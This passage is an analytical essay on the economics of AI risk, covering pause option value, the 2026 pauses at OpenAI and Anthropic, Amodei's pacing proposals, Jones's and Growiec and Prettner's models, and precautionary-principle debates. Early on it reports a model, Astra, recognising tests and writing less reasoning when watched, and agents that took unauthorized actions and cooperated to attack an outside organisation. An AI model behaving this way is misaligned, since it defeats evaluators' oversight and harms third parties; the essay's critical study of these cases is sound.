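Gan's paper is best read as a calculation of how much safety research would have to achieve. It is not evidence that a pause would work, because Gan derives the productivity of safety research from the AI Futures Project's judgment that capping risk, with outside assessors to measure it, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent, and treats that cap as equivalent to a year's pause. Gan reports that lower estimates of the danger leave the 57 per cent requirement unchanged, but only because the ceiling falls too. If the ceiling and the productivity of research were held fixed, a full-speed risk of 25 per cent would lower the requirement to about 35 per cent by the same formula.

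More safety research doesn't always require delay either. In the companion paper, Gan considers a case where the extra computing power for safety research comes from customers and capability research continues on schedule. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, and customers lose about a ninth of the services they would have had during those 18 months. On these numbers, a good part of the protection comes from giving safety research more computing power, and the rest has to come from giving it more time.

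### What the companies did with their pauses

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work after their models broke into other organisations' systems or looked capable of it. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks because its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. The company used the time to tighten its security and run more safety tests.

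The testers found that Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested. They also tried to read its written reasoning, but it wrote down much less when told that people were reading it. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. The delay did bring knowledge, though part of it was that the tests weren't very informative.

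The worked example shows how much that matters. Suppose tests during the wait always pass a good technology but also pass a harmful one half the time. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 30, exactly the same as building at once. (A model that recognises a test may still behave honestly, so Astra's tests may have missed less than half of what mattered, or more.)

Anthropic used its summer pause mostly for repairs. The company stopped work in some training environments while it installed real-time monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set security criteria that each reassigned team had to meet. Product teams stopped developing new features. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan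 to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems when it later delayed training its next model.

Fixing 18,000 issues may make harm from frontier AI less likely, even though it doesn't show whether the technology is good or harmful. Arrow and Fisher's kind of model leaves out this effect, because there the technology is good or harmful from the start and people only find out which, but the effect is easy to add. If waiting reveals nothing but lowers the probability of harm from 20 per cent to *x*, it is worth 50(1 − *x*) − 100*x*, which exceeds 30 when *x* is below about 13 per cent. So a delay can be worthwhile even if everyone is still uncertain at the end, provided the work cuts the risk by at least a third. Nobody has measured whether the 18,000 repairs, many of which may have been trivial, cut the risk of losing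 control of an AI system, or by how much.

Gans could reasonably argue that some of this evidence supports his side. The companies learned that agents would cooperate to attack an outside organisation because they ran the agents. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that its Mythos 5 model showed "motivated reasoning" by holding on to its initial belief that it was in a simulation. That finding also came from an accident. Running the models produced the evidence, and stopping gave people a chance to act on it. Roon, a popular pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, suggested pausing next time before anyone loses control, which would be safer but would produce less evidence to study.

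Outsiders also have trouble judging what a delay achieved. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by a software developer, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start in January. Anthropic decides when the security work is good enough, and it kept releasing products in the meantime. The developer still believes something was postponed, because Anthropic mentioned the delay in its prospectus, where false statements have legal consequences. That is decent evidence of a delay, but it doesn't show how much safer the next model will be.

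### Amodei's speed limit

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addresses the condition in the 1974 papers without mentioning them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so studying them to understand dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks today's models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and that another year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would spend the time on more careful operations, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens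 inside a model) and testing.

This is the right test, and Amodei's answer is plausible, but it creates a problem for his argument. If a pause in 2023 would have taught us little because the models were too weak, then most of what we know now came from building stronger ones, as Gans would expect. Someone could say in 2029 that the models of 2026 were also too weak to teach us much. Amodei's argument requires today's models to resemble the dangerous ones closely enough for the lessons to carry over. Gans's results depend on the same thing, since the guarantee becomes harder to achieve if safety knowledge loses its value as models improve.

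Amodei (2026) became more specific in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects the idea that AI is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how people build AI, so they should keep building it but slow down enough to do it properly. He considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and proposes legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on AI improving AI, and rules to pace the frontier as a whole.

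The fourth and most novel part would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei worries that AI systems may soon be able to build their successors without human help, and a wait between generations would keep that process from getting out of control. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself and may lengthen it. The Tech Trenches post says safety and security work is exempt, and criticizes the company for deciding for itself which work counts.

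This keeps an option open while preserving most of the immediate benefit, because the wait by itself doesn't stop customers from using the new model. If the loss from waiting in the worked example is 2 instead of 10, the break-even probability of harm falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent.

Fourteen days may be too short to learn much. After the first warning signs, OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to connect its own agents with the Hugging Face break-in, which is within a 60-day wait but far longer than a 14-day one. The AI Futures Project suggests a nine-month lag for the models that companies use in AI research. In Gan's scenario, a company would need a 21-month lag to delay its progress by one year, partly because its computing power keeps growing. Compared with those lags, the 14-day rule is mostly a chance to establish the practice of waiting.

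In his fifth part, Amodei prefers thresholds to limits on computing power. An agency would stop a model that reached some level of capability without the safety and security to match. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter for investors, notes that Amodei's proposals on testing would let the government block a model's internal training as well as its release, and thinks these powers together come close to a licence to train. So Amodei, who opposes a pause, is proposing a full veto point. His threshold has one advantage over a fixed 60-day wait, which ends even if nobody has learned anything, because it holds a company back until its safeguards are good enough and no longer. The disadvantage is that nobody can say how long that will take, which is a worry given the history of the SunZia permits.

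Parekh adds that the heads of OpenAI published an essay the same day calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, with companies raising those limits only as they prove their safeguards. The essay didn't specify a waiting period or who would enforce the limits.

### When delay can't be undone either

Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. For people who die before a cure is found, the harm from delay is irreversible. Sunstein accepted that both sides of a decision can carry irreversible losses, and some critics conclude that irreversibility favors neither side.

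Option value depends on which choices remain open afterwards. A society that waits two years and then finds that AI is safe can still build it, but one that builds AI and loses control can't go back. The deaths during the delay are permanent, but they don't take away the choice to build. They count towards the loss from waiting, and may make it very large. In the worked example, the break-even probability is the loss from waiting divided by the harm avoided, so if the loss is 20 instead of 10, the break-even probability rises from 10 to 20 per cent, and waiting is no better than building. The comparison of deaths from delay with deaths from extinction works in the same way.

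A rival may build the technology while we wait, which would take the choice away from us. Suppose this happens with probability *r*, and everyone then shares the benefits and harms. The outcome if the rival builds is worth 20 on average, so waiting is worth 40(1 − *r*) + 20*r*, which is better than building now as long as *r* is below a half. If the rival instead keeps the benefits and we share only the harm, we lose 20 on average when it builds. Waiting is then worth 40 − 60*r*, which is better than building now only if *r* is below one in six.

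In these sums, our version is as likely to prove harmful as the rival's, so getting there first secures the benefits but doesn't reduce the danger. A company that wants to hurry for the sake of safety has to claim that it would build the technology more carefully than its rival even while hurrying.

American companies also face pressure from each other. Rodriguez says that OpenAI's safety framework, as updated in 2025, allows it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. This is a good argument for rules that bind all the companies in a country, but such rules would not bind China, the rival most people have in mind.

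The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If the estimate is right, the leader can delay for some time, but not indefinitely. With Gan's figures and the same ceiling, a lead that allowed only six months of delay would require safety research to be 72 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, instead of 57 per cent. A lead of two years would lower the requirement to 41 per cent. This is why Amodei combines his call to slow down with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and better protection against the theft of models. If these measures work, they give the leader more time to learn before anyone else forces the decision.

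Mowshowitz thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei believes, and doesn't regard China as a strong objection to a pause. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country, which would remove the objection about rivals. Amodei would still have two other reasons not to pause, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this, but Mowshowitz can find no explanation of how Amodei would discover that he was wrong in time to stop.

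## What a small chance of catastrophe justifies

Waiting has option value only if people use the time to learn something. The size of a possible disaster is a separate reason for caution, and it applies even to harm that people could later repair. Dean Ball's hypothetical $5 trillion cyberattack would be a repairable catastrophe, while the loss of the Coosa River's snails was permanent but hardly a catastrophe. Human extinction would be both irreversible and catastrophic, so arguments about AI often fail to separate irreversibility from size. Justifying caution by the size of a disaster also requires estimating its probability, which is hard to do for AI risks.

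### The price of a 1 per cent risk

The simplest approach is to put a dollar value on the risk, as governments do with road deaths. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. Economists derive such figures from what people will pay to avoid small dangers. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death.

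The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applied this price to AI. Avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person, which is more than a year of American output per head (about $85,000). The $100,000 is a single payment to protect perhaps forty years of life, so if the danger lies ten or twenty years ahead, Jones suggests that spending 5 to 10 per cent of income a year could be appropriate. He compares this with Covid, which had a death rate of about 0.3 per cent and led Americans to give up nearly 4 per cent of a year's output, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

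Paying to remove a danger makes sense only if the money works. In Jones's model, spending *x* lowers the chance of extinction from its starting value δ₀ to

δ₀[(1 − φ) + φe^(−α*x*)],

where φ is the share of the risk that money could ever remove and α is how effectively it does so. In his main case the risk is 1 per cent over ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of it, and a whole year's output would remove half of that half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years, which cuts the risk to 0.67 per cent. For the United States that is about $4.7 trillion a year.

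The amount worth spending to reduce the risk falls quickly as the risk gets smaller. Jones recommends spending 8.3 per cent of output when the risk is 0.5 per cent, but nothing when it is 0.1 per cent. By his formula, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 0.24 per cent. Across ten million combinations of assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output, but it was zero in a third of them, usually because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

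None of this counts future generations. If people value one future generation as large as today's, spending in the main case rises to 29.5 per cent. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more spending on catastrophic risks. They think a democratic government could not accept arguments based on the distant future, because those arguments would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now.

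The weakest part of Jones's calculation is its assumption about how effective the spending would be. Nobody knows how far the risk from AI would fall if a year's output were spent on reducing it, and there aren't nearly enough safety researchers to absorb $4.7 trillion a year. But one estimate put worldwide spending on reducing catastrophic AI risk at $50 million in 2020, and 1 per cent of American output is 6,000 times that. The model is therefore decent evidence that spending was too low, though it is a poor guide to how much to spend.

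If half a percentage point of extra growth is at stake, a two-year halt would cost about $9,000 per American. At the same $10 million a life, the halt is worth that cost if it lowers each person's chance of dying by at least 0.09 percentage points. If better AI would also have prevented a million deaths a year worldwide, the reduction has to be about 0.12 points. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent would therefore favour the halt if it removed about an eighth of the risk, while someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent would oppose the halt even if it removed all of it.

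### Growth against extinction

Jones's spending model assumes that somebody will build advanced AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) had already considered whether anyone should. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, but each year of use carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everybody. Jones values a year of life at $250,000, about six times what an average American consumes in a year. A 1 per cent chance of losing that is equivalent to losing about 6 per cent of a year's consumption. The 10 per cent gain is larger, so another year of AI is worth having.

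As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to a year's consumption. They should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. People should then run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, and accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction along the way. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. They should then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk of extinction.

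If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the loss starts at 12 per cent, which is more than the 10 per cent gain, so nobody should switch the AI on, whichever value of γ is right.

In a second version of the model, people face the danger once, at the moment they adopt AI, and growth then rises from 2 to 10 per cent a year. Jones calculated the highest risk of extinction worth taking:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10%, and AI halves the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
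|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite consumption hardly changes the answer, because the good that consumption can do has a ceiling. Jones prefers these values. With γ at 1 or below, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, a conclusion he finds unappealing.

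Longer lives justify far more risk than greater wealth does, so the case for building dangerous AI is stronger when it rests on curing disease than on growth. Halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones also discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, so the value of a person's remaining life rises from 50 years (1/0.02) to 67 (1/0.015). A 75 per cent chance of keeping those 67 years is worth 50 years, so people would accept a risk of about 25 per cent for the medicine alone.

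That defence is weaker if people could have the same cures later at less risk, because the gamble then only brings the cures forward. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay while safety research lowers the danger, but his model leaves out that option. An extension of his work, *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, adds the option of a pause and economic growth without advanced AI, and finds that such growth weakens the case for taking high risks.

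Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of one person in ten. Many people think extinction is worse and would want lower limits than his. Poorer people might want higher limits, since extra consumption is worth more to them. The model therefore gives no single limit that everyone should accept, even if they all agree about the danger.

### The economics of p(doom)

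Researchers use "p(doom)", half in jest, for the probability that AI destroys humanity. In a paper first circulated in 2025, Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break it into four steps. AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task arrives with probability *p*₁. It takes over the important decisions with probability *p*₂. Its goals conflict with human survival from the start with probability *p*₃. If they don't, they may still go wrong later in a way nobody can correct, with probability *p*₄. Then

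p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

If each step has a 50 per cent chance, the total is 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19 per cent. Splitting up the total is useful because two people who agree on it may want different policies. One may expect a takeover and hope to get the AI's goals right, while the other may think people can prevent a takeover.

Growiec and Prettner then calculate how much risk of extinction a planner acting for all humanity should accept. They assume that a takeover by well-behaved AI would raise growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year. They set γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, at 1.5, between Jones's first two cases. On these assumptions, the planner should accept an immediate risk of at most 0.28 per cent. The limit rises to 45 per cent with a γ of 1 and falls to about one in 87,000 with a γ of 2.

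These limits are mostly much lower than Jones's, even though the assumed growth is three times as fast. Most of the difference comes from the value placed on a year of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple, *C*, of the least a person can survive on. When γ is 1.5, a year of life is worth 2(√*C* − 1) years of consumption. Their published limits imply a *C* of about 47,000, which would mean that an American could survive on about a dollar a year. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If *C* is 16, the value falls to six years, and the highest acceptable risk rises from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent.

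Their conclusion that a planner should avoid such AI unless it is almost completely safe therefore depends on a very high value of life. Their case for spending more on safety is more robust. Even with a γ of 1, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year to avoid a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because when consumption grows by 30 per cent a year, the sacrifice leaves people about seven years behind where they would have been.

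Growiec and Prettner also assume that very fast growth is impossible unless AI takes over, because human decisions would slow it down. If people could stay in charge and still get much of the growth, they would have less reason to gamble. In practice, there is no planner to make this choice. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make it, and think these people's careers suggest an unusual appetite for risk.

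### When the expected loss has no limit

The calculations so far assume a single disaster with a single probability. Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) considers the case where nobody knows how bad a catastrophe could be.

Suppose a disaster could cost $1 billion, $10 billion, $100 billion and so on, without limit. If each size is a hundredth as likely as the one before, the probabilities are 99 per cent, 0.99 per cent and so on, and the expected loss in billions is 0.99 + 0.099 + 0.0099 + …, which comes to $1.1 billion. If each size is a tenth as likely as the one before, the probabilities are 90 per cent, 9 per cent, 0.9 per cent and so on. Every size then adds another $0.9 billion, and the sum grows for ever. Economists say that a distribution has a fat tail when the probabilities of extreme outcomes fall this slowly. (Weitzman's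 exact definition is that they fall more slowly than exponentially.)

Weitzman argued that knowing little about a danger is a reason to assign more probability to extreme outcomes. People learn about a danger from past experience, which includes few or no extreme cases, so even after learning all they can, they have to leave some probability on outcomes far worse than any they have seen. Using 22 climate studies, he estimated a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C, though he called the estimate unbelievably crude.

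His main result, known as the dismal theorem, is that if the tail is fat enough, the expected loss has no finite limit. A small amount of extra consumption in the worst future then appears to be worth any sacrifice today, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, pointed out that the theorem applies only in the special case where fat tails combine with strong aversion to risk. It fails if probabilities fall fast enough as outcomes get worse, or if there is a limit to how bad the worst outcome can be. Weitzman himself put a limit into his model by giving the survival of civilisation a very large but finite value, but the answer then depends heavily on the value chosen.

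Extinction is the natural limit on the losses AI could cause. At $10 million each, the lives of eight billion people are worth $80 quadrillion. If no loss can exceed that, the endless sum in the example stops at about $8 billion. The dismal theorem therefore doesn't justify unlimited precaution against AI, at least for someone who counts only people alive today. But it does support Weitzman's distrust of any cost-benefit analysis that leaves out the worst cases, which would include a study that counted the growth from AI and ignored the chance of extinction.

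### Avoiding the worst case

In the 2006 article that set out his rule about irreversible harm, Cass Sunstein also proposed a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. Under it, regulators take special measures against a possible catastrophe even if they can't say how likely it is, much as a household buys insurance. They still have to count the cost of the measures and any new dangers the measures create.

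Maximin is a far stricter rule. A person who follows it compares only the worst outcome of each option and picks the least bad. They would never cross a road to collect a million dollars, because a car might kill them. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) considers the rule a terrible idea for most regulation but describes four conditions under which it is attractive.

One condition for using maximin is that the worst case is very bad and not improbable. Frontier AI meets this condition for anyone who accepts Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction. But at those odds ordinary cost-benefit analysis would usually support strong precautions too, so that person hardly needs maximin.

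Another condition is that the worst case is very unlikely but so bad that eliminating it is still worthwhile on average. Whether AI meets this condition depends on the cost of eliminating the danger. Jones would spend a great deal on safety to counter a 1 per cent risk, but he wouldn't give up AI that brought growth of 10 per cent a year, because 1 per cent is below every limit in his table.

Sunstein's third condition is a fat tail, which he describes as very bad outcomes being more probable than merely bad ones. This is stricter than Weitzman's definition, since in the example with the endless sum, larger losses are still less likely than smaller ones. A permanent loss of control over AI might meet Sunstein's condition, because a system that could kill a billion people despite everyone's resistance could perhaps kill the rest as well. Cyberattacks don't seem to meet it, because small ones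 are common and nobody has seen an enormous one.

The last condition is Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can assign probabilities at all. It fits frontier AI best, though many people do offer numbers. Even here, Sunstein advises caution about using maximin if eliminating the danger would be very expensive or would forfeit large gains. He adds that a new technology may offer a small or unknown chance of a "miracle", the opposite of the worst case. AI that cured most diseases would be one, and a ban would give up the chance of it. Maximin is therefore easier to defend for inexpensive measures such as testing than for a ban.

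Maximin also shares a flaw with Kelly's rule for gamblers, since it can't choose between options that could all end in extinction.

### When nobody knows the odds

Tyler Cowen thinks radical uncertainty should make people less impressed by warnings about AI. In a 2023 post on his blog, Marginal Revolution, he argued that nobody foresaw at the start where printing or fossil fuels would lead, and that nobody can foresee the results of AI either. He considers extinction a distant possibility, but no more worth singling out than any other imagined future, since those are distant too. He also suspects that people grow gloomier the longer they argue about AI, because it is easier to describe destruction than to see how a complicated new world would work. He would therefore go ahead with AI, as people did with fire.

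In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander accused Cowen of reasoning that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. He imagined an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. We would not know what the aliens wanted, and nobody would find that reassuring.

Alexander then considered three better arguments that Cowen might have been making. The first is that major inventions have never wiped out humanity, so AI is unlikely to. Alexander answered that one can choose other precedents. By his count, more intelligent human species have replaced less intelligent ones about a dozen times, and each time the older species died out. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures, and so has a 1 per cent chance. But those futures needn't be equally likely, and anyone can lower the figure by adding more of them. The third is that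 nobody has proved the danger. Alexander replied with an example from early 2020. Doctors, he says, told people there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between humans, when nobody had yet studied the question.

These replies are good, but Alexander's own rule for ignorance has a similar weakness. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. But a person could know nothing about whether AI will kill everybody, some people or nobody, and those three outcomes can't each have a 50 per cent chance. So ignorance alone doesn't justify a probability of either 1 per cent or 50 per cent. Alexander's figure for extinction, 33 per cent, comes from years of thinking about the details, a method Cowen distrusts.

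Cowen's remark about vivid disasters is still a reason to lower an estimate that rests on one detailed story. But it applies equally to detailed stories about cures and abundance, and if nobody can foresee where AI will lead, nobody can count on growth of 10 per cent a year. When both the harms and the benefits are uncertain, people decide by the presumption they started with, and the case for an exception is an argument against that presumption.

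Alexander ends by joking that America has designed a society that excels at strangling innovation, and has finally met a problem that only obstructionists and overactive regulators can solve.

### What people estimate

The largest survey that Jones cites is by Katja Grace and colleagues, who in 2023 questioned more than 2,500 researchers with papers at leading AI venues. They asked some of them how likely advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for the human species, and the median answer was 5 per cent. They asked others how likely a human inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome. The median answer was 10 per cent, even though the second event is a special case of the first and can't be more likely. The wording alone can evidently double such an estimate. The mean answers were above 10 per cent because a minority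 gave very high figures.

Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, are much less worried. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 of them for a tournament in 2022, and their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, compared with 3 per cent among the tournament's AI experts. Skill at forecasting elections and wars may not carry over to an event that has never happened. The survey and the tournament also took place several years ago, before the models and break-ins of 2026.

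In a more recent forecast, from March 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent on average, according to Growiec and Prettner. That figure covers all causes, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. Growiec and Prettner quote a warning that these forecasters risk nothing by predicting survival, because nobody would be left to score the forecast if it were wrong.

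Individuals disagree far more. Growiec and Prettner take their figures from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause. The list gives estimates of below 0.01 per cent for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, 10 to 25 per cent for Dario Amodei, and above 95 per cent for Eliezer Yudkowsky. It gives 50 per cent for Hinton, while Common Dreams reported 10 to 20 per cent, so even one person's estimate can depend on when and how they were asked.

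Putting some of these estimates into Jones's two models, with γ at 2, gives very different policies:

| Estimate | Risk | Best yearly spending on safety | Build for growth of 10% a year? | Build if AI also halves the death rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Under 0.01% | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 5% of output | Yes | Yes |
| AI researchers, general question | 5% | 33% of output | No, but only just | Yes |
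| AI researchers, question about control | 10% | 40% of output | No | Yes |
| Alexander | 33% | 51% of output | No | No |

The figures in the spending column are too high for anyone who expects the danger to be spread over a century, because Jones's model puts it all within ten years. They also apply his model to risks well above the 2 per cent maximum in his main cases. Still, whether to spend something on safety depends much less on the risk estimate than whether to build does, so superforecasters and worried researchers could agree on a large safety budget while disagreeing about a ban.

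People who agree about the risk can also disagree about a ban because they value consumption differently. With γ close to 1, Jones's limit for growth alone is 35 per cent, and every "No" in the table becomes a "Yes". With Growiec and Prettner's main assumptions, the limit is 0.28 per cent, and even the superforecasters' estimate exceeds it.

The decision to build should depend on the risk that remains after precautions. If γ is 2, someone who puts that risk at 10 per cent today and wants AI only for the growth should oppose building now. If safety research later reduced the risk to 4 per cent, the same person should support building.

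## Whether the argument would license precaution against any new technology

Scott Alexander conceded that the first vaccination could have produced a pathogen that killed everybody. An opponent can say something similar about almost any invention. A powerful radio transmitter might attract hostile aliens, and a better battery might upset the balance between two nuclear powers. Both stories end in irreversible, global ruin, and nobody can prove either false. If such a story were enough to remove the presumption in favour of building, opponents could remove it for almost any new technology.

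An argument proves too much if it would also establish conclusions that its supporters reject. People who want precaution for frontier AI but not for nuclear plants face this objection, because their opponents can also describe a catastrophe caused by nuclear plants. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what "could" means in the premise about the worst harms that frontier AI could do. The objection succeeds if "could" means only that nobody can rule the harm out. It may fail if "could" means that there is evidence of how the harm would come about, but then someone has to produce that evidence.

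### Why "better safe than sorry" forbids everything

Cass Sunstein made the best-known version of the objection in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), before he worked out his own narrower rules about irreversible and catastrophic harm. He accepts the weak precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty is no excuse for doing nothing. He attacks the strong one, under which governments must regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation expensive. He thinks the strong principle forbids every course of action, including inaction, so its fault is that it gives no guidance, not that it is too cautious.

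Long drug trials protect patients from bad medicines, but they also keep good medicines from people who will die waiting. If a country bans nuclear power, its utilities will probably burn more coal. Even a rule with no such side effects costs money, and people with less money tend to die younger. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death range from $7 million to $50 million. Sunstein cites a proposed limit on arsenic in American drinking water that would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives, or more than a hundred. By those estimates, the limit would also have caused between 4 and 29 deaths a year. Sunstein doesn't vouch for the estimates, but under the strong precautionary principle a possible risk is enough to rule out a choice, so officials may neither adopt the limit nor reject it.

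He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at one danger at a time. They notice losses more than missed gains, and they tend to imagine that nature is benign.

*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) builds on work by the philosopher Neil Manson, who identified the fault more exactly. Manson found the same three parts in every version of the principle. A damage condition specifies the harm, a knowledge condition specifies how much people must know about whether the activity would cause it, and a remedy specifies what they should do. In the version he called the catastrophe principle, the harm is catastrophic and the knowledge condition requires only that the activity could possibly cause it.

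Manson compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. The standard reply is that, for all we know, God punishes people who believe for that reason. Likewise, a precaution might cause a catastrophe. A ban on frontier AI, for example, might leave humanity without a vaccine it needs to survive a pandemic. The catastrophe principle would therefore forbid both building frontier AI and banning it.

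The obvious way to keep the precautionary principle from applying to every new technology is to require more evidence of danger. But Turner and Hartzell point out that too high a standard would exclude the dangers people invented the principle for, which are those that science doesn't yet understand.

### Three repairs and their costs

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed one way to narrow the precautionary principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, he would use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, only under four conditions. It must be impossible to assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes, and decision-makers must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The other options must have unacceptably bad possible outcomes, and those threats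 must be realistic.

A natural way to define "realistic" is to require a mechanism, meaning a chain of steps from the technology to the ruin, with evidence for each step. This requirement rules out the hostile aliens, but it also rules out any danger whose mechanism nobody has discovered. Manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as safe refrigerants around 1930, when no chemist could have explained how they would damage the ozone layer.

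Gardiner's other conditions are harder to apply here. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes his claim that they capture our intuitions about the central cases. Most people also care more than a little about the growth and cures that AI might bring, so his rule as a whole doesn't support banning it.

The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, thinks Gardiner avoids paralysis by choosing only easy cases. His own answer to Sunstein is proportionality, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that meet this requirement.

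Suppose we hold precautions to the same standard as technologies, and ask whether there is some evidence of a path from them to global catastrophe. A law that makes companies test their models would be acceptable, since nobody has evidence that testing could end the world. A ban enforced by bombing data centres might not be. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. If the data centre belonged to a nuclear power, the path from the air strike to catastrophe would be short and well understood. The drawback of using the same standard is that people have to study the precaution as carefully as the danger, and they may have to reject a drastic measure even when no milder one would work.

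A third repair is to ignore any danger whose probability is below some floor. Steel points out that this can't prevent paralysis on its own, because the dangers of the precaution may be above the floor too. The floor is also hard to set. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which is hardly negligible. Small risks also add up. If 30 laboratories each run a one-in-10,000 risk per year of starting a pandemic, the chance that at least one does so within ten years is about 3 per cent.

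So a probability floor is best for screening out far-fetched stories before anyone spends money on them. It is not much use when nobody can assign probabilities, and for those cases Sunstein himself accepted an Anti-Catastrophe Principle in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005).

Together these repairs give a test. The developer of a technology loses the presumption in favour of building if

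- there is a chain of steps from the technology to irreversible harm on a global scale, with evidence for each step;
- the chance of that harm, allowing for mistakes in the reasoning, is at least one in a million; and
- some precaution would reduce the danger without failing the same test itself, in which case people should choose the least costly one.

The one-in-a-million figure is arbitrary, but raising or lowering it tenfold changes few of the verdicts below.

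### Nuclear power

Scott Aaronson was working on AI safety at OpenAI when he wrote *Should GPT exist?*, whose passage on nuclear power prompted Alexander's essay on betting. Anti-nuclear activists in the 1970s and 1980s were certain of their cause and feared meltdowns, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. Aaronson argues that they tied up nuclear power in bureaucracy and drove up its cost, which forced the world to burn more fossil fuel and helped cause today's climate crisis.

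According to *These Are The Safest (And Deadliest) Energy Sources*, which uses Our World in Data's numbers, accidents and air pollution from coal kill about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, compared with fewer than 0.1 for nuclear power. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* calls the fossil fuel estimates conservative because they describe European power plants with good pollution controls.

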